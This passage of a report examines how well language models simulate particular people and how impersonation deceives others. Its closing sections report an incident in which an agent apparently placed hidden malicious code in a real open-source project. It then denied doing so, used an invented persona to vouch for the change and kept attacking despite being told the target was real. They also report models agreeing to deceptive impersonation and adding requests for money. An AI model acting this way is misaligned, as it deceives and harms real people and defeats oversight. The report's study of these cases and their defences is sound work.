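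| Information about the person in the prompt | Agreement | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full twins beat random answers by 0.119 in agreement. The language model accounts for 0.105 of that without any information about the person, and the demographic facts add 0.012. The hundreds of further answers, on everything from anxiety to financial literacy, add 0.002, which is not statistically significant. (The model with no personal information still has a small correlation because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

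The full record raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197. Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can improve while agreement doesn't. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Their demographic twins both answer 3, so each is off by one point. Their full twins answer 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but are in the right order.

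How much sorting does 0.20 buy? If people's answers and twins' answers both follow a bell curve, then for two people picked at random the chance that their twins are in the right order is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

With $r = 0.20$ this is 56%, compared with 50% for a coin.

The choice of language model doesn't seem to explain the low correlation. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a model fine-tuned on the dataset, but none beat GPT-4.1, the model they had started with, which reached 0.232 in its best setting. They also trained a conventional statistical model separately for each outcome, using the same personal records plus the real answers of up to 650 other participants to the same question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29. The personal records evidently contain little that bears on these questions, or at least little that either method could find.

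In the same comparison, the conventional model needed real answers from about 180 people before it sorted the rest as well as the twins did, and the twins needed none. A company with a new question can therefore pay for some computing instead of a small survey, which is a useful but modest saving.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues name five ways twins differ from the people they are supposed to match: insufficient individuation, stereotyping, representation bias, ideological biases and hyper-rationality.

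Insufficient individuation means the twins are too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was 0.175 of the scale away from the model's answer with no personal information, and 0.252 away from the answer of the person it simulated. The model starts with an expectation of how people in general respond, and 500 answers from one person shift that expectation too little.

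Low variation is not always a fault. When the evidence about someone is weak, the guess with the smallest expected error is close to the average, so a set of such guesses varies less than the real answers. With a correlation of 0.20, the best guesses would spread only a fifth as widely. Making the twins' answers vary realistically would increase their errors, so a builder has to choose between small errors and a realistic spread. Better evidence of a fault is that the extra information about each person hardly reduced the errors.

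Stereotyping means that when twins' answers do vary, they tend to follow the person's demographics. The full twins' answers differed from the demographic twins' answers by only 0.132 of the scale, and were much closer to them than to the people's own answers. Two retired churchgoers from Ohio will therefore tend to get similar twins even if they have opposite temperaments.

The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues call this representation bias and suspect the cause is the training data, which contains more text from some groups than from others. Part of the effect for moderates may have a simpler explanation, since a twin whose answers stay near the middle of the scale will be closer to people who also answer near the middle.

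Some errors consistently went in one direction. Compared with their targets, the twins expressed more trust in other people and more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found online advertising less intrusive. They rated ideas as less creative if the ideas came from a human. A suspicious man's twin may therefore be less suspicious than he is because the twins tend to be more trusting than their targets.

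The last distortion, hyper-rationality, means that the twins' answers show too much knowledge and too few mistakes. Adding a third option to a choice often changes which of the first two people prefer, but it didn't have this effect on the twins. They did show some human errors in famous experiments. For instance, they stuck with the default option in a classic study but not in a newly written one. Peng and colleagues think the model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic study. Park and colleagues' 0.98 may have the same explanation, since all five of their experiments came from published papers.

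### Newer models and other sources of data

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) repeated the Twin-2K-500 test with several newer models, mostly open ones. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, so the best model only equalled the 2025 result. For single questions, the correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers might produce.

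They also calculated a profile correlation, which compares one person's answers across several questions with the twin's. These correlations were medium to large. Park and colleagues had reported correlations much higher than 0.20 because, as Peng and colleagues point out, Park's team calculated them across questions for each person. Most people have similar profiles. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Twin-2K-500 participants averaged 4.00 for agreeableness, 3.93 for conscientiousness and 3.75 for openness, but only 2.87 for extraversion and 2.71 for neuroticism. Twins that all had these average scores would have high profile correlations with most people but would not distinguish any one person from another.

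Zhang and Ma tested whether a personality questionnaire measures the same thing in language-model twins as in people. One requirement, metric invariance, is that each question relates equally strongly to the underlying trait in both groups. If "I worry a lot" is a weak sign of neuroticism in people but a nearly perfect one in twins, equal scores mean different things in the two groups. No model met the requirement in their main test, and more than half the questions failed, often because the twins' answers tracked the trait more closely than people's answers do.

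Statistical repairs had limited success. Stretching the twins' answers to match the distribution of human answers made the correlations across people worse. Correcting the average error on each question with a sample of real answers fixed the averages but left the correlations almost unchanged. Both results are to be expected, because a correction that treats everyone alike can't add information about any one person. Better inputs helped more, and a prompt with only the earlier answers most relevant to personality worked nearly as well as the full record, and sometimes better.

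Chat archives and social media posts are much easier to get than two-hour interviews, so it matters whether they can supply the same information. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models a person's Facebook posts and had them complete a 60-question personality test as that person. They compared the results with the models' answers without any posts and with answers drawn at random from the general population's score distribution. The posts didn't consistently help, and adding more didn't reliably reduce the error. For people with very high or very low scores, the models often predicted scores near the middle.

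Di Cursi and colleagues then gave the models the person's real trait scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 could turn these into consistent answers, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. So GPT-4, at least, was worse at inferring the personality from the posts than at answering as someone with that personality. All four models are now old, and a current one might be better at inferring personality. The finding still fits the chat experiments, where a man's archive showed far more of his style than of his opinions.

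The best recent correlation comes from a survey that wasn't designed for building twins. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed the same households for decades. They tried 60 ways of building the twins and tested them on 183 held-out questions. The highest agreement was 78.8%, and the highest correlation across people was 0.590, almost three times the correlation in the 19 studies.

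Presenting a person's past answers as a raw dialogue worked better than turning them into a written portrait. Letting the model reason first helped it sort people but did not improve agreement. More answers helped throughout, but with diminishing returns.

None of that is likely to explain a jump from 0.20 to 0.59. The more probable reason is that the held-out questions came from the same panel as the answers in the prompt. The panel asks about work, family, household equipment and how people spend their time, and the answers are related. For example, someone who reports being retired will probably report no commute. A person's income and anxiety score are much less useful for predicting whether they would share a particular fake headline, which is the kind of question Peng and colleagues asked.

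### What each figure is good for

Scoring the same twins both ways is the easiest way to reconcile the high and low headline figures. Peng and colleagues' twins had an agreement of 0.748 and a correlation of 0.20. If people were about as consistent on the new questions as in Twin-2K-500 (0.817), which is a guess, the twins' normalised accuracy would be 0.748/0.817, or 0.92, and the headline could have been 92%. The model with no personal information would have scored 0.90 on the same measure.

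Normalised accuracy is therefore useful mainly next to the score of a twin with less information. For decisions about individuals, the correlation across people says more, and it also shows how much uncertainty remains. If a person's answer is a bell curve before anyone consults the twin, then afterwards the curve's width is $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ of what it was:

| Correlation across people | Pairs in the right order | Uncertainty left about one person |
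|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (full twins, new studies) | 56% | 98% |
| 0.29 (above the conventional model's best) | 59% | 96% |
| 0.59 (best household-panel twins) | 70% | 81% |

At a correlation of 0.20, a twin is nearly useless for learning what one particular person thinks. It can still be useful when someone makes many low-stakes decisions and only the average result matters. If a charity wrote to the 10% of people on its list whose twins seemed most willing to give, those people would be, on average, about a third of a standard deviation more willing than the rest.

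At 0.59, a twin could reasonably fill in missing survey answers if the questions resemble ones the person did answer and someone checks a sample against real replies. It would still put three out of ten pairs in the wrong order, which is too many for deciding who gets a loan or telling a doctor what an unconscious patient would have wanted.

When researchers use twins to estimate averages, errors about individuals can cancel out, but only if some are too high and others too low, and many of the twins' errors go in the same direction. In the 19 studies, the twins' average differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues calculate is roughly the error to expect from asking ten people. This may be accurate enough for trying out the wording of a question before a real survey, but researchers who want to know how large an effect is will need the real survey.

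Twins' errors are also hard to predict. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five experiments for both people and twins. The range of the experts' estimates contained the real effect among people in all five experiments, but the effect among twins in only two. Zhang and Ma recommend using twins only for tasks where someone has already compared them with people.

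Park's team also cautions, in Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, that such systems have some way to go before anyone can rely on them. Peng and colleagues suggest treating twins as well-informed advisers instead of copies. Knowing how many countries there are in Africa is useful in an adviser, but it is a defect in a twin that votes or negotiates for someone who doesn't know it. The correlations were also lower than average on political questions and on questions where one answer sounds more respectable than the others, which weakens the case for using twins as stand-ins for voters.

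## Whether imitating a person requires general intelligence

The models in the chat experiments were far from generally intelligent, yet some passed as particular people for a few minutes. But there is a serious argument that a perfect imitation of a thinker would have to think at least as well as the thinker. Both can be true, because an imitation can be good enough for its purpose long before it is perfect, and how much intelligence it needs depends on that purpose.

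### The argument that it does

Suppose a model is given a mathematician's notes up to the words "the proof works because". It can continue in her style by writing something plausible about symmetry, but to give a high probability to the sentence she actually wrote next, it must work out her proof or at least narrow the possibilities to a few.

The general version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that nothing in the task of predicting human text prevents a model from becoming more intelligent than the humans who wrote it. One of his examples is a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Writing such a line is easy, because the writer picks the primes first and multiplies them. Predicting the primes from the product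 means factoring it, and nobody knows a practical way to do that on existing computers if the primes are large enough.

Ordinary text contains milder cases of writing that is harder to predict than to produce. The results section of a scientific paper reports how an experiment came out, which the researchers may not have been able to foresee. A person can spend an hour on a rap verse, while a model has only a limited number of computing steps to predict each word. Predicting which mistake someone will make also takes knowledge that the person doesn't need in order to make it. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who reproduces a person's errors without being equally error-prone herself.

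A standard formula makes the argument more exact. Let $p$ be the true probabilities of the possible next tokens given the text so far, and $q$ the probabilities that the model assigns. The average penalty in training is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\log q(x)] = H(p) + D(p \,\|\, q)$$

$H(p)$ is the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor. $D(p \,\|\, q)$, which is never negative, is the additional loss from the model's own errors. A human reader would have a large $D$ on the list of primes and on the mathematician's notes, so a model that has reached human ability can still lower its loss by improving.

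The formula doesn't show how small $D$ is for any existing model, or how small it must be for a particular use. Yudkowsky wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was still less smart than a human in many ways. In the discussion below the essay, he agreed with a modest reading of his claim, that the difficulty of the task doesn't stop at human ability, just as it doesn't for chess or calculating the digits of pi. A critic in the same discussion wanted the task to include a performance threshold. Predicting text well enough to function as a typical human is clearly easier than predicting the next word on the internet almost perfectly. The argument therefore refutes the idea that training on human text limits a model to human ability, but it doesn't show that a passable imitation of one person requires even human-level ability.

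The essay ends by denying that GPTs are imitators or simulators. One reply quotes this line, distinguishes the training objective from the trained model, and keeps janus's word "simulator" for the model. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar distinction between a model's training task and what the model is. The distinction matters here because a simulation of a person doesn't have to predict that person's exact words. It samples one of many possible continuations, which only has to be believable.

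Imitating someone believably can be much easier than predicting their exact words, as one of Yudkowsky's examples shows. He imagines someone making up nonsense words and ending with "mongo". Only an extraordinary mind could give that word a probability of 20% in advance, but an imitation could end with some other silly word and the person's friends wouldn't notice. A believable imitation takes more thinking when people can check more of it. If a colleague asks the mathematician for her proof and checks it, the remark about symmetry will no longer be convincing.

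### The argument that it does not

People check very little in a short chat. The friends who played the impersonation game relied mostly on a few cues of style and manner. A person's opinions are also easier to imitate than it might seem, because many other people share them. In the 19 survey studies, a model with no information about the person matched that person's answers almost as closely as one with the full record.

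The effect of a chat's length can be made roughly quantitative. Suppose a judge is equally likely to face the real person or the simulation, and let $\varepsilon$ be the simulation's average error $D$ per token. Over $n$ tokens the errors add up, and a result called Pinsker's inequality limits the distinguishing advantage of any judge, however perceptive:

$$\text{Adv} \le \sqrt{\frac{n\,\varepsilon}{2}}$$

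Suppose the error is 0.001 per token, which is probably far smaller than that of any existing simulation. Five replies of 20 tokens each make 100 tokens, so the advantage is at most 0.22, and the best possible judge is right at most 61% of the time. After 100 such replies the limit reaches 1, so it no longer rules out a judge who is always right. An error too small to notice in one conversation can become obvious over weeks of messages.

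The average error also doesn't show where the model fails. A model may predict a physicist's greetings and jokes very well but her physics badly. If only one message in a hundred is about physics, the average error stays low, and a judge who asks only about everyday topics won't find the weakness.

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) tested this with harder material in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a much weaker model than those behind current chatbots, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They then asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers per question from the model without picking the best ones. Participants tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five. The 25 experts on his work did better than chance, but substantially worse than the researchers had expected. Readers of philosophy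 blogs performed about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants were near chance.

GPT-3 could not have done Dennett's work, but it didn't need that ability to imitate his answers, because he had published his views for decades and a single answer can restate them. The participants also couldn't ask follow-up questions, which is how philosophers usually find out whether someone understands a position. The experiment shows that a few paragraphs of expert prose may not give even an expert enough evidence to judge reliably whether thought went into them.

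### Facts that nobody wrote down

Another objection is that a model, however intelligent, can't read what its target never recorded, and most people record very little. In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) roughly estimate that a person could usefully write down about 10,000 pages of memories. They base this on the memoirs of Casanova (3,700 pages) and Saint-Simon (8,000 pages), neither of whom can have included everything. Alexey Turchin, who simulated himself, had written about 1,000 pages. By this estimate, his simulation had a tenth of what he could have told it, and the estimate excludes everything he couldn't put into words.

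The usual reply is that the model already learned much of the rest in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. Turchin didn't have to explain what a Soviet school was like in the 1980s, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the names of his university professors. Some facts about a person also predict far more than others. Age, birthplace and native language help predict much of someone's behaviour, while the name of a literature teacher matters only if somebody asks for it. Turchin wrote down the most predictive facts first, and thinks he may have covered 70% of his important memories with that tenth of the total.

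However, a model learns from pretraining what is typical, and a typical detail can be wrong for the individual. Turchin's simulation tended to be more vulgar and aggressive than he is, and sometimes invented memories of vulgar behaviour. He blames stereotypes about men of his age and nationality. When he had the model predict more facts about him from the existing list, its predictions were plausible but generic. About a thousand people graduated from his school in the 1980s, and he could find only one memoir by any of them, so a model could hardly have learned from pretraining what was particular to that school.

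The digital twins had the same weakness. Their answers stayed close to those of their targets' demographic groups. A more intelligent model would draw better inferences from the same pages, but no model, however intelligent, could tell which of two histories happened if both fit those pages equally well. General intelligence would therefore not be enough for a faithful imitation, whether or not it is necessary.

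### A simulation scored by its target

Sideloading, a term from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, means building a model of a living person with that person's help and correcting it until it behaves like them. Turchin's version uses a facts file of about 300,000 tokens, a memory file of about 800,000 tokens, mostly diaries from fifteen years, and chat logs that show his style. He also gives the model about thirty rules for using this material and for writing the character's thoughts, actions and surroundings as well as his speech. Several of the models he tried in 2024 could hold only part of the facts file.

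Turchin scored the results on three measures. For facts, he asked about kindergarten, university, friends and particular years, and estimated that 70% of the answers were correct. For manner, he judged whether each answer was "me or not me", showed samples to two friends, and settled on a score of 20%. For new insight, he asked for an interesting tweet, among other things. The tweets were mostly banal, and he scored this measure near zero.

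These numbers are Turchin's own impressions of a model of himself. He knew which answers came from the model, and he warns that a person who talks to such a model for long may start to sound like it. The insight score also lacks a comparison with how often Turchin himself would have a brilliant idea when asked for a tweet, which is presumably not every time.

Still, the order of the scores fits both arguments. The model could find the facts in the prompt, but it had to come up with new ideas that were both good and recognisably Turchin's. When questions became complex, it also tended to fall back into the manner of an AI assistant and use knowledge that Turchin doesn't have. It could often deal with these questions, but not as he would. Manner scored low, although style was the easier part in the chat experiments. This is probably because Turchin used a prompt without fine-tuning, which tends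 to leave tone weak, and because he judges his own manner more strictly than anyone else would.

The makers' later claims, also self-assessments, are higher for facts but only slightly higher for insight. *OpenSideloading* (2025), a guide to the method, puts factual accuracy at close to 100% in the best case, but calls jokes "currently weak" and insight "currently limited". The makers also claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model that could sometimes think like a particular person, in addition to answering in roughly that person's style, though they expected no insights of genius from it in 2025.

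### Three weeks as Igor Kiriluk

*Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* (2026) describes a more ambitious attempt to simulate a person. Kiriluk was a Russian scientist and transhumanist who died in 2022, and the program built to simulate him is an agent, meaning that it acts on its own as well as answering. His private messages, his scientific papers and his mother's recollections came to about 4,000 pages. The builder gave high-level instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which wrote about 31,000 lines of code.

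Each full reply takes about 25 steps. The program loads its memory of earlier conversations and a list of current facts, which overrides the older archive. Other steps generate a mood and aches from his illnesses, and decide whether he will answer willingly. Claude then plans the reply, Gemini 3 Pro writes it, and Claude edits it. Claude alone wrote too cleanly for Kiriluk, and Gemini alone drifted out of character. Between conversations, the agent restarts itself and chooses something to do.

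Kiriluk's closest friend wrote that the agent conveys his style, slang and interests very accurately. In its first 22 days, the agent held more than 740 sessions and produced nine articles, two presentations and a seminar plan. These totals come from Claude Code, and some of its other figures conflict with the builder's. For example, it gives 15 to 30 seconds for a full reply, while the builder gives three to five minutes. Nobody seems to have compared the articles with Kiriluk's own work, so the number produced is little evidence of their quality.

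The agent's failures are more informative. Its builder has to correct errors every day. It often forgets things, and it keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished doctorate. An early version would accept that one of his articles had already been published, then talk in later conversations about finishing it. The builder used the list of current facts to fix this. Kiriluk was somewhat preoccupied with the doctorate in life too, but he had reached a preliminary defence of his dissertation three months before he died.

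Models also get stuck in such loops when they aren't imitating anyone. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* describes that model's 419 days in a shared online environment for AI agents. When something blocked its work, the model posted hundreds of nearly identical messages about waiting, and it sometimes identified the loop but continued anyway. Another model wrote this summary, which carries a warning about possible errors. Some of the Kiriluk agent's trouble may therefore come from models' general weakness at long tasks, which a larger archive wouldn't fix.

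### Knowledge helps, longer reasoning doesn't

Sideloads are single cases with partial judges. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, provide broader evidence, although about groups of people and not individuals. They combined 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other tasks, and had 45 models predict what share of a group would choose each option. The score compares the model's prediction $Q$ with the real shares $P$ and with an even split $U$:

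$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If people split 70 to 30 and the model predicts 60 to 40, the distance is 0.10. Predicting an even split would give a distance of 0.20, twice as large, so the model scores 50. In practice, the denominator is an average over each dataset. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.80, and ten models did worse than an even split.

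Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Across eight models, they correlated at 0.939 with results on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, but at only 0.48 with results on competition mathematics. That would suggest that simulating people depends more on broad knowledge than on skill at hard problems, but eight models are too few to be sure. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 0.69 to 0.99 for the first correlation and from −0.34 to 0.89 for the second. Larger models also tend to be better at most things, so the correlation with MMLU-Pro doesn't show that knowledge itself causes the improvement.

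Tests with extra reasoning give more direct evidence about whether a model must do a person's thinking to imitate them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it could reason at length before answering. GPT-4.1 also did slightly worse with step-by-step reasoning, and o4-mini gained just over a point with more reasoning effort. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes the predictions too rational, because people often answer such questions using quick rules of thumb. A model doesn't have to think hard about a question to predict a hurried answer to it. This might not hold for the mathematician's proof, which is unlike most survey questions.

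The training that turns a base model into an assistant had mixed effects. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with versions trained to follow instructions. They sorted the questions by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and 1 when every option gets an equal share. Instruction training raised scores by up to 40 points where people agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and above an entropy of about 0.8 the training lowered scores. For a question with two options, that is a split of about 76 to 24, so the training did harm even on some questions with a clear majority.

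This is probably because the training favours one best response over a range of responses, which suits an assistant better than a simulator. Questions on which people differ are also the ones that could help tell individuals apart. But a model can perfectly predict a group's 50–50 split without being able to predict any one person's answer, so the result doesn't directly apply to individuals. It still shows that a more useful assistant isn't always a better simulator, even though more capable models did better overall.

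### Minutes, single answers and months

Passing as a particular person in a short chat doesn't require general intelligence. Fine-tuned models with eight billion parameters did it in a substantial share of three-minute conversations. The most capable models of 2026 have much more ability than this requires. ChatGPT 5.2 passed as human in the much longer Finnish games, though it didn't have to imitate a particular person. Models that work only from a prompt are still weak at matching tone, but the remedy is training on the person's messages, not more intelligence.

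When a model predicts a person's answer to a single question about tastes, opinions or everyday choices, the main limit at present seems to be information about the person. Newer models did no better in the 19 survey studies, while the more closely related questions in the household panel helped a great deal. Frontier models can give a believable answer to almost any such question, but often can't give the answer that the person would give. Questions that call on the person's expertise also require some of that expertise from the model. For example, predicting a physicist's opinion of a new result takes enough physics to understand the result, as well as knowledge of which arguments she tends to distrust.

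Doing the person's work for months is harder still, because most jobs keep bringing new kinds of problem. Duration alone doesn't make it harder, since a chess engine that plays like a particular player could do so for years without being able to do anything else. A simulated researcher, by contrast, would have to learn from failed experiments, remember in May what she promised in March, and have ideas that are both good and recognisably hers. That is close to the definition of general intelligence, at least across the range of the job, and the simulation must also resemble a specific person.

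Judging by the Kiriluk agent, the models of early 2026 could write complex software and keep up a familiar manner for three weeks, but only with daily repairs. Newer models may last longer. A fair test would give a simulation a month of someone's work and have colleagues grade the results alongside that person's own, without knowing which were which. No such test seems to exist yet. Growing success at long technical tasks can't replace it, because tests of those tasks measure whether the work gets done, not whether it gets done the way a particular person would do it.

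Harms that need only a short chat or a believable answer therefore meet the third condition for a new problem, because they can arise before AI has general intelligence. This is mostly not true of harms that depend on months of skilled, varied work in someone's name.

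## Impersonation used to deceive other people

Fraud by impersonation works when someone acts on a message because of who seems to have sent it. It needs only a short exchange. A mother would probably ignore a stranger who wrote that he had crashed his car and needed $2,000, but she might send the money within a minute if she believed the same message came from her son.

Impersonating someone is misuse when a person directs the model to do it, and misalignment when an AI agent adopts a false identity without being asked because it helps with its task. In both cases, the recipient can't see who is typing and has to trust the name, the account and the writing style.

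### When a person directs the model

In May 2025 the FBI warned that someone had been impersonating senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages, often sent to other officials and their contacts. The sender was trying to get into personal accounts, which could then help reach more victims. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on a State Department cable about an impostor who had used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

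Other attempts that year succeeded at first. Singapore's police reported that a finance director had transferred more than US$499,000 after a video call with what looked like his company's executives. In Italy, callers using an imitation of the defence minister's voice got nearly €1 million from the businessman Massimo Moratti, supposedly to free kidnapped journalists. The police in both countries traced and froze the money.

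These frauds relied mostly on the impersonated person's voice, face and high office. Only the Rubio cable mentions writing style. The frauds show that a false identity can be worth a lot of money, but they provide little evidence about language models that have learned how one person writes and what that person knows.

A model that simulates a specific person could add personal details to an impersonation. In an example from Shi and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a particular student and wrote to the student's mother about a crash, a concussion and medical bills of more than $2,000. It also apologised about the car, which the parents had helped to buy the year before. Someone with only a recording of the student's voice wouldn't have known that the parents had helped.

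Shi and colleagues report that every model they tested agreed to deceptive impersonation. They write in the introduction that the models "readily agreed", but later that they "eventually agreed", and they add in a footnote that many refused when asked directly. Some then asked for money anyway, without being instructed to, because of other details in the prompt. The refusals were therefore easy to get around, though the paper doesn't give the number of attempts. These requests for money fall between misuse and misalignment, since a person set up the impersonation but the model added the request.

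Telling people to watch for messages that sound wrong won't help much. If one in 1,000 messages that seem to come from a woman's friends were written by the best simulation in the three-minute chats, and she judged them as accurately as the judges in those chats did, she would flag about three in ten of the genuine messages. Only about one in 530 of the messages she flagged would therefore be fake. People are less suspicious in daily life than in an experiment about AI, so she would raise fewer false alarms but also miss more fakes.

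### An agent with an invented colleague

The clearest case of an agent using false identities on its own initiative comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. In July 2026, AISI was running agents on simulated computer networks, where each had to find hidden data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

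In the most serious run, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a real open-source program was connected to its task. Anyone can propose a change to such a program, and a volunteer called a maintainer decides whether to accept it. Mythos 5 proposed a change containing hidden malicious code. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to, noticed the code and posted a warning.

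The agent denied it. It then used a second account, in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, to vouch for the change, and used the first account to thank her for her independent verification. Willison's *Incident Report* (2026) reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning, which shows that the model planned the second post so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". Demir, who had thought he was arguing with humans, told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly (interview carried in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*).

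The agent doesn't seem to have impersonated any real person. AISI's technical report, as Willison quotes it, describes an account "masquerading as another human user" and emails sent "under fabricated personas". The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* also refers to fabricated identities. None of these sources names a real person whose identity the agent took, so by this report's definition the incident involved deception but not person simulation. The agent exploited the ordinary assumption that two accounts belong to two people, so it didn't need anyone's old messages.

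That assumption can be costly. Let $E$ be an endorsement from an unknown account. A maintainer who sees it should update the odds that a change is honest as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{honest} \mid E)}{P(\text{malicious} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{malicious})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{honest})}{P(E \mid \text{malicious})}$$

Suppose a change is equally likely to be honest or malicious. An endorsement from an independent reviewer who approves 90% of honest changes and 10% of malicious ones raises the chance that the change is honest to 90%. But if an attacker can create accounts at will and always supplies an endorsement, while only one honest change in five attracts one, an endorsement lowers that chance to 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the same endorsement can be strong evidence for or against a change, depending on how easily attackers can create new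 identities.

AISI found no real-world harm from these events, and cautions that it saw only a few, under unusual conditions. It also says this was the first time it had seen risks around autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The Record reports that earlier deception documented by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was aimed at automated graders, not people.

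### Loophole or misalignment

After reading the published prompt, Schneier concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. AISI's account partly supports him. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because this hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. A configuration error also made the task look unsolvable within its intended scope to some agents, although others with the correct instructions behaved the same way.

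Even if Schneier is right about the rules, this is still misalignment as defined here, because alignment concerns what users intend as well as what they remember to forbid. An employee who forged references to win a contract couldn't excuse it by saying that nobody had told him not to.

A better defence would be that the agent thought it was in an exercise. Mythos 5 referred to the maintainers as "personas" and wrote that they were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained its behaviour. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary and continue from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and edited it to suggest, or state outright, that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the evaluation. They then let the model continue,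 using another model to fake the internet's responses so that nobody could be harmed.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The loophole reading can't explain those three attacks, although the model may have given the order less weight because a summary is an unusual place for one.

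Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. One of the model's arguments was that the maintainer's project contained an instruction file for Claude, so the maintainer must be an AI. A human who uses Claude to write code would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the maintainer was real and we would expect more bad arguments for a false conclusion than for a true one. The gap between the model's answers and its actions is stronger evidence. The excuse that someone is simulated may also become harder to dismiss as more online accounts are run by programs.

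The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to outsiders. Mythos 5 attempted this in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four attempted it in 1% or fewer. These figures don't measure how often the models adopted false identities. Astra usually wrote that the responses it received were fabricated, and Anthropic's newer models often suspected they were being tested for alignment, so their lower rates may not reflect better intentions.

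### What each remedy covers

A digital signature proves that a message came from whoever holds a particular secret key. The sender's software computes the signature from the message and the key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. This stops a stranger from posing as a colleague whose public key the recipient already has. Signatures wouldn't have exposed Lena Brandt, because her messages could have been validly signed with a key made that morning. Signatures also don't help if a program operates the sender's own device, as ChatGPT can now do with Apple messages on a Mac, because the message then comes from the real account.

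Calling the supposed sender on a number the recipient already had is a good defence against the frauds on executives. It works however well the model imitates someone, because the recipient doesn't have to judge the imitation. But the second channel has to be independent of the first, and the second account in the AISI incident only looked independent. If the person is invented, there is nobody to call. The lack of anyone to call gives a maintainer some evidence that a contributor is invented, but many real contributors to open-source projects are also known only by a username.

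Checking the code instead of the people stopped the attack. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Demir ran the code in an isolated environment and had Claude help him examine it, and that the maintainer rejected the change. Once someone has confirmed that code is malicious, it no longer matters how many people vouch for it. A request for money can't be tested this way, because a genuine transfer and a fraudulent one can look the same apart from who asked.

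Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people interacting with them know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark generated content in a machine-readable way. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. They work for companies that want to comply, such as one whose assistant answers customers in an employee's name, but a fraudster who runs his own software will ignore them. Hidden statistical marks are also unreliable in texts of only a few words.

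The Act also requires people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes to disclose this, but its definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video, not text. A separate duty to label text applies only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Neither duty covers a private written message in a friend's style. Even an agent that discloses that it is Anna's AI assistant can lie about what Anna approved.

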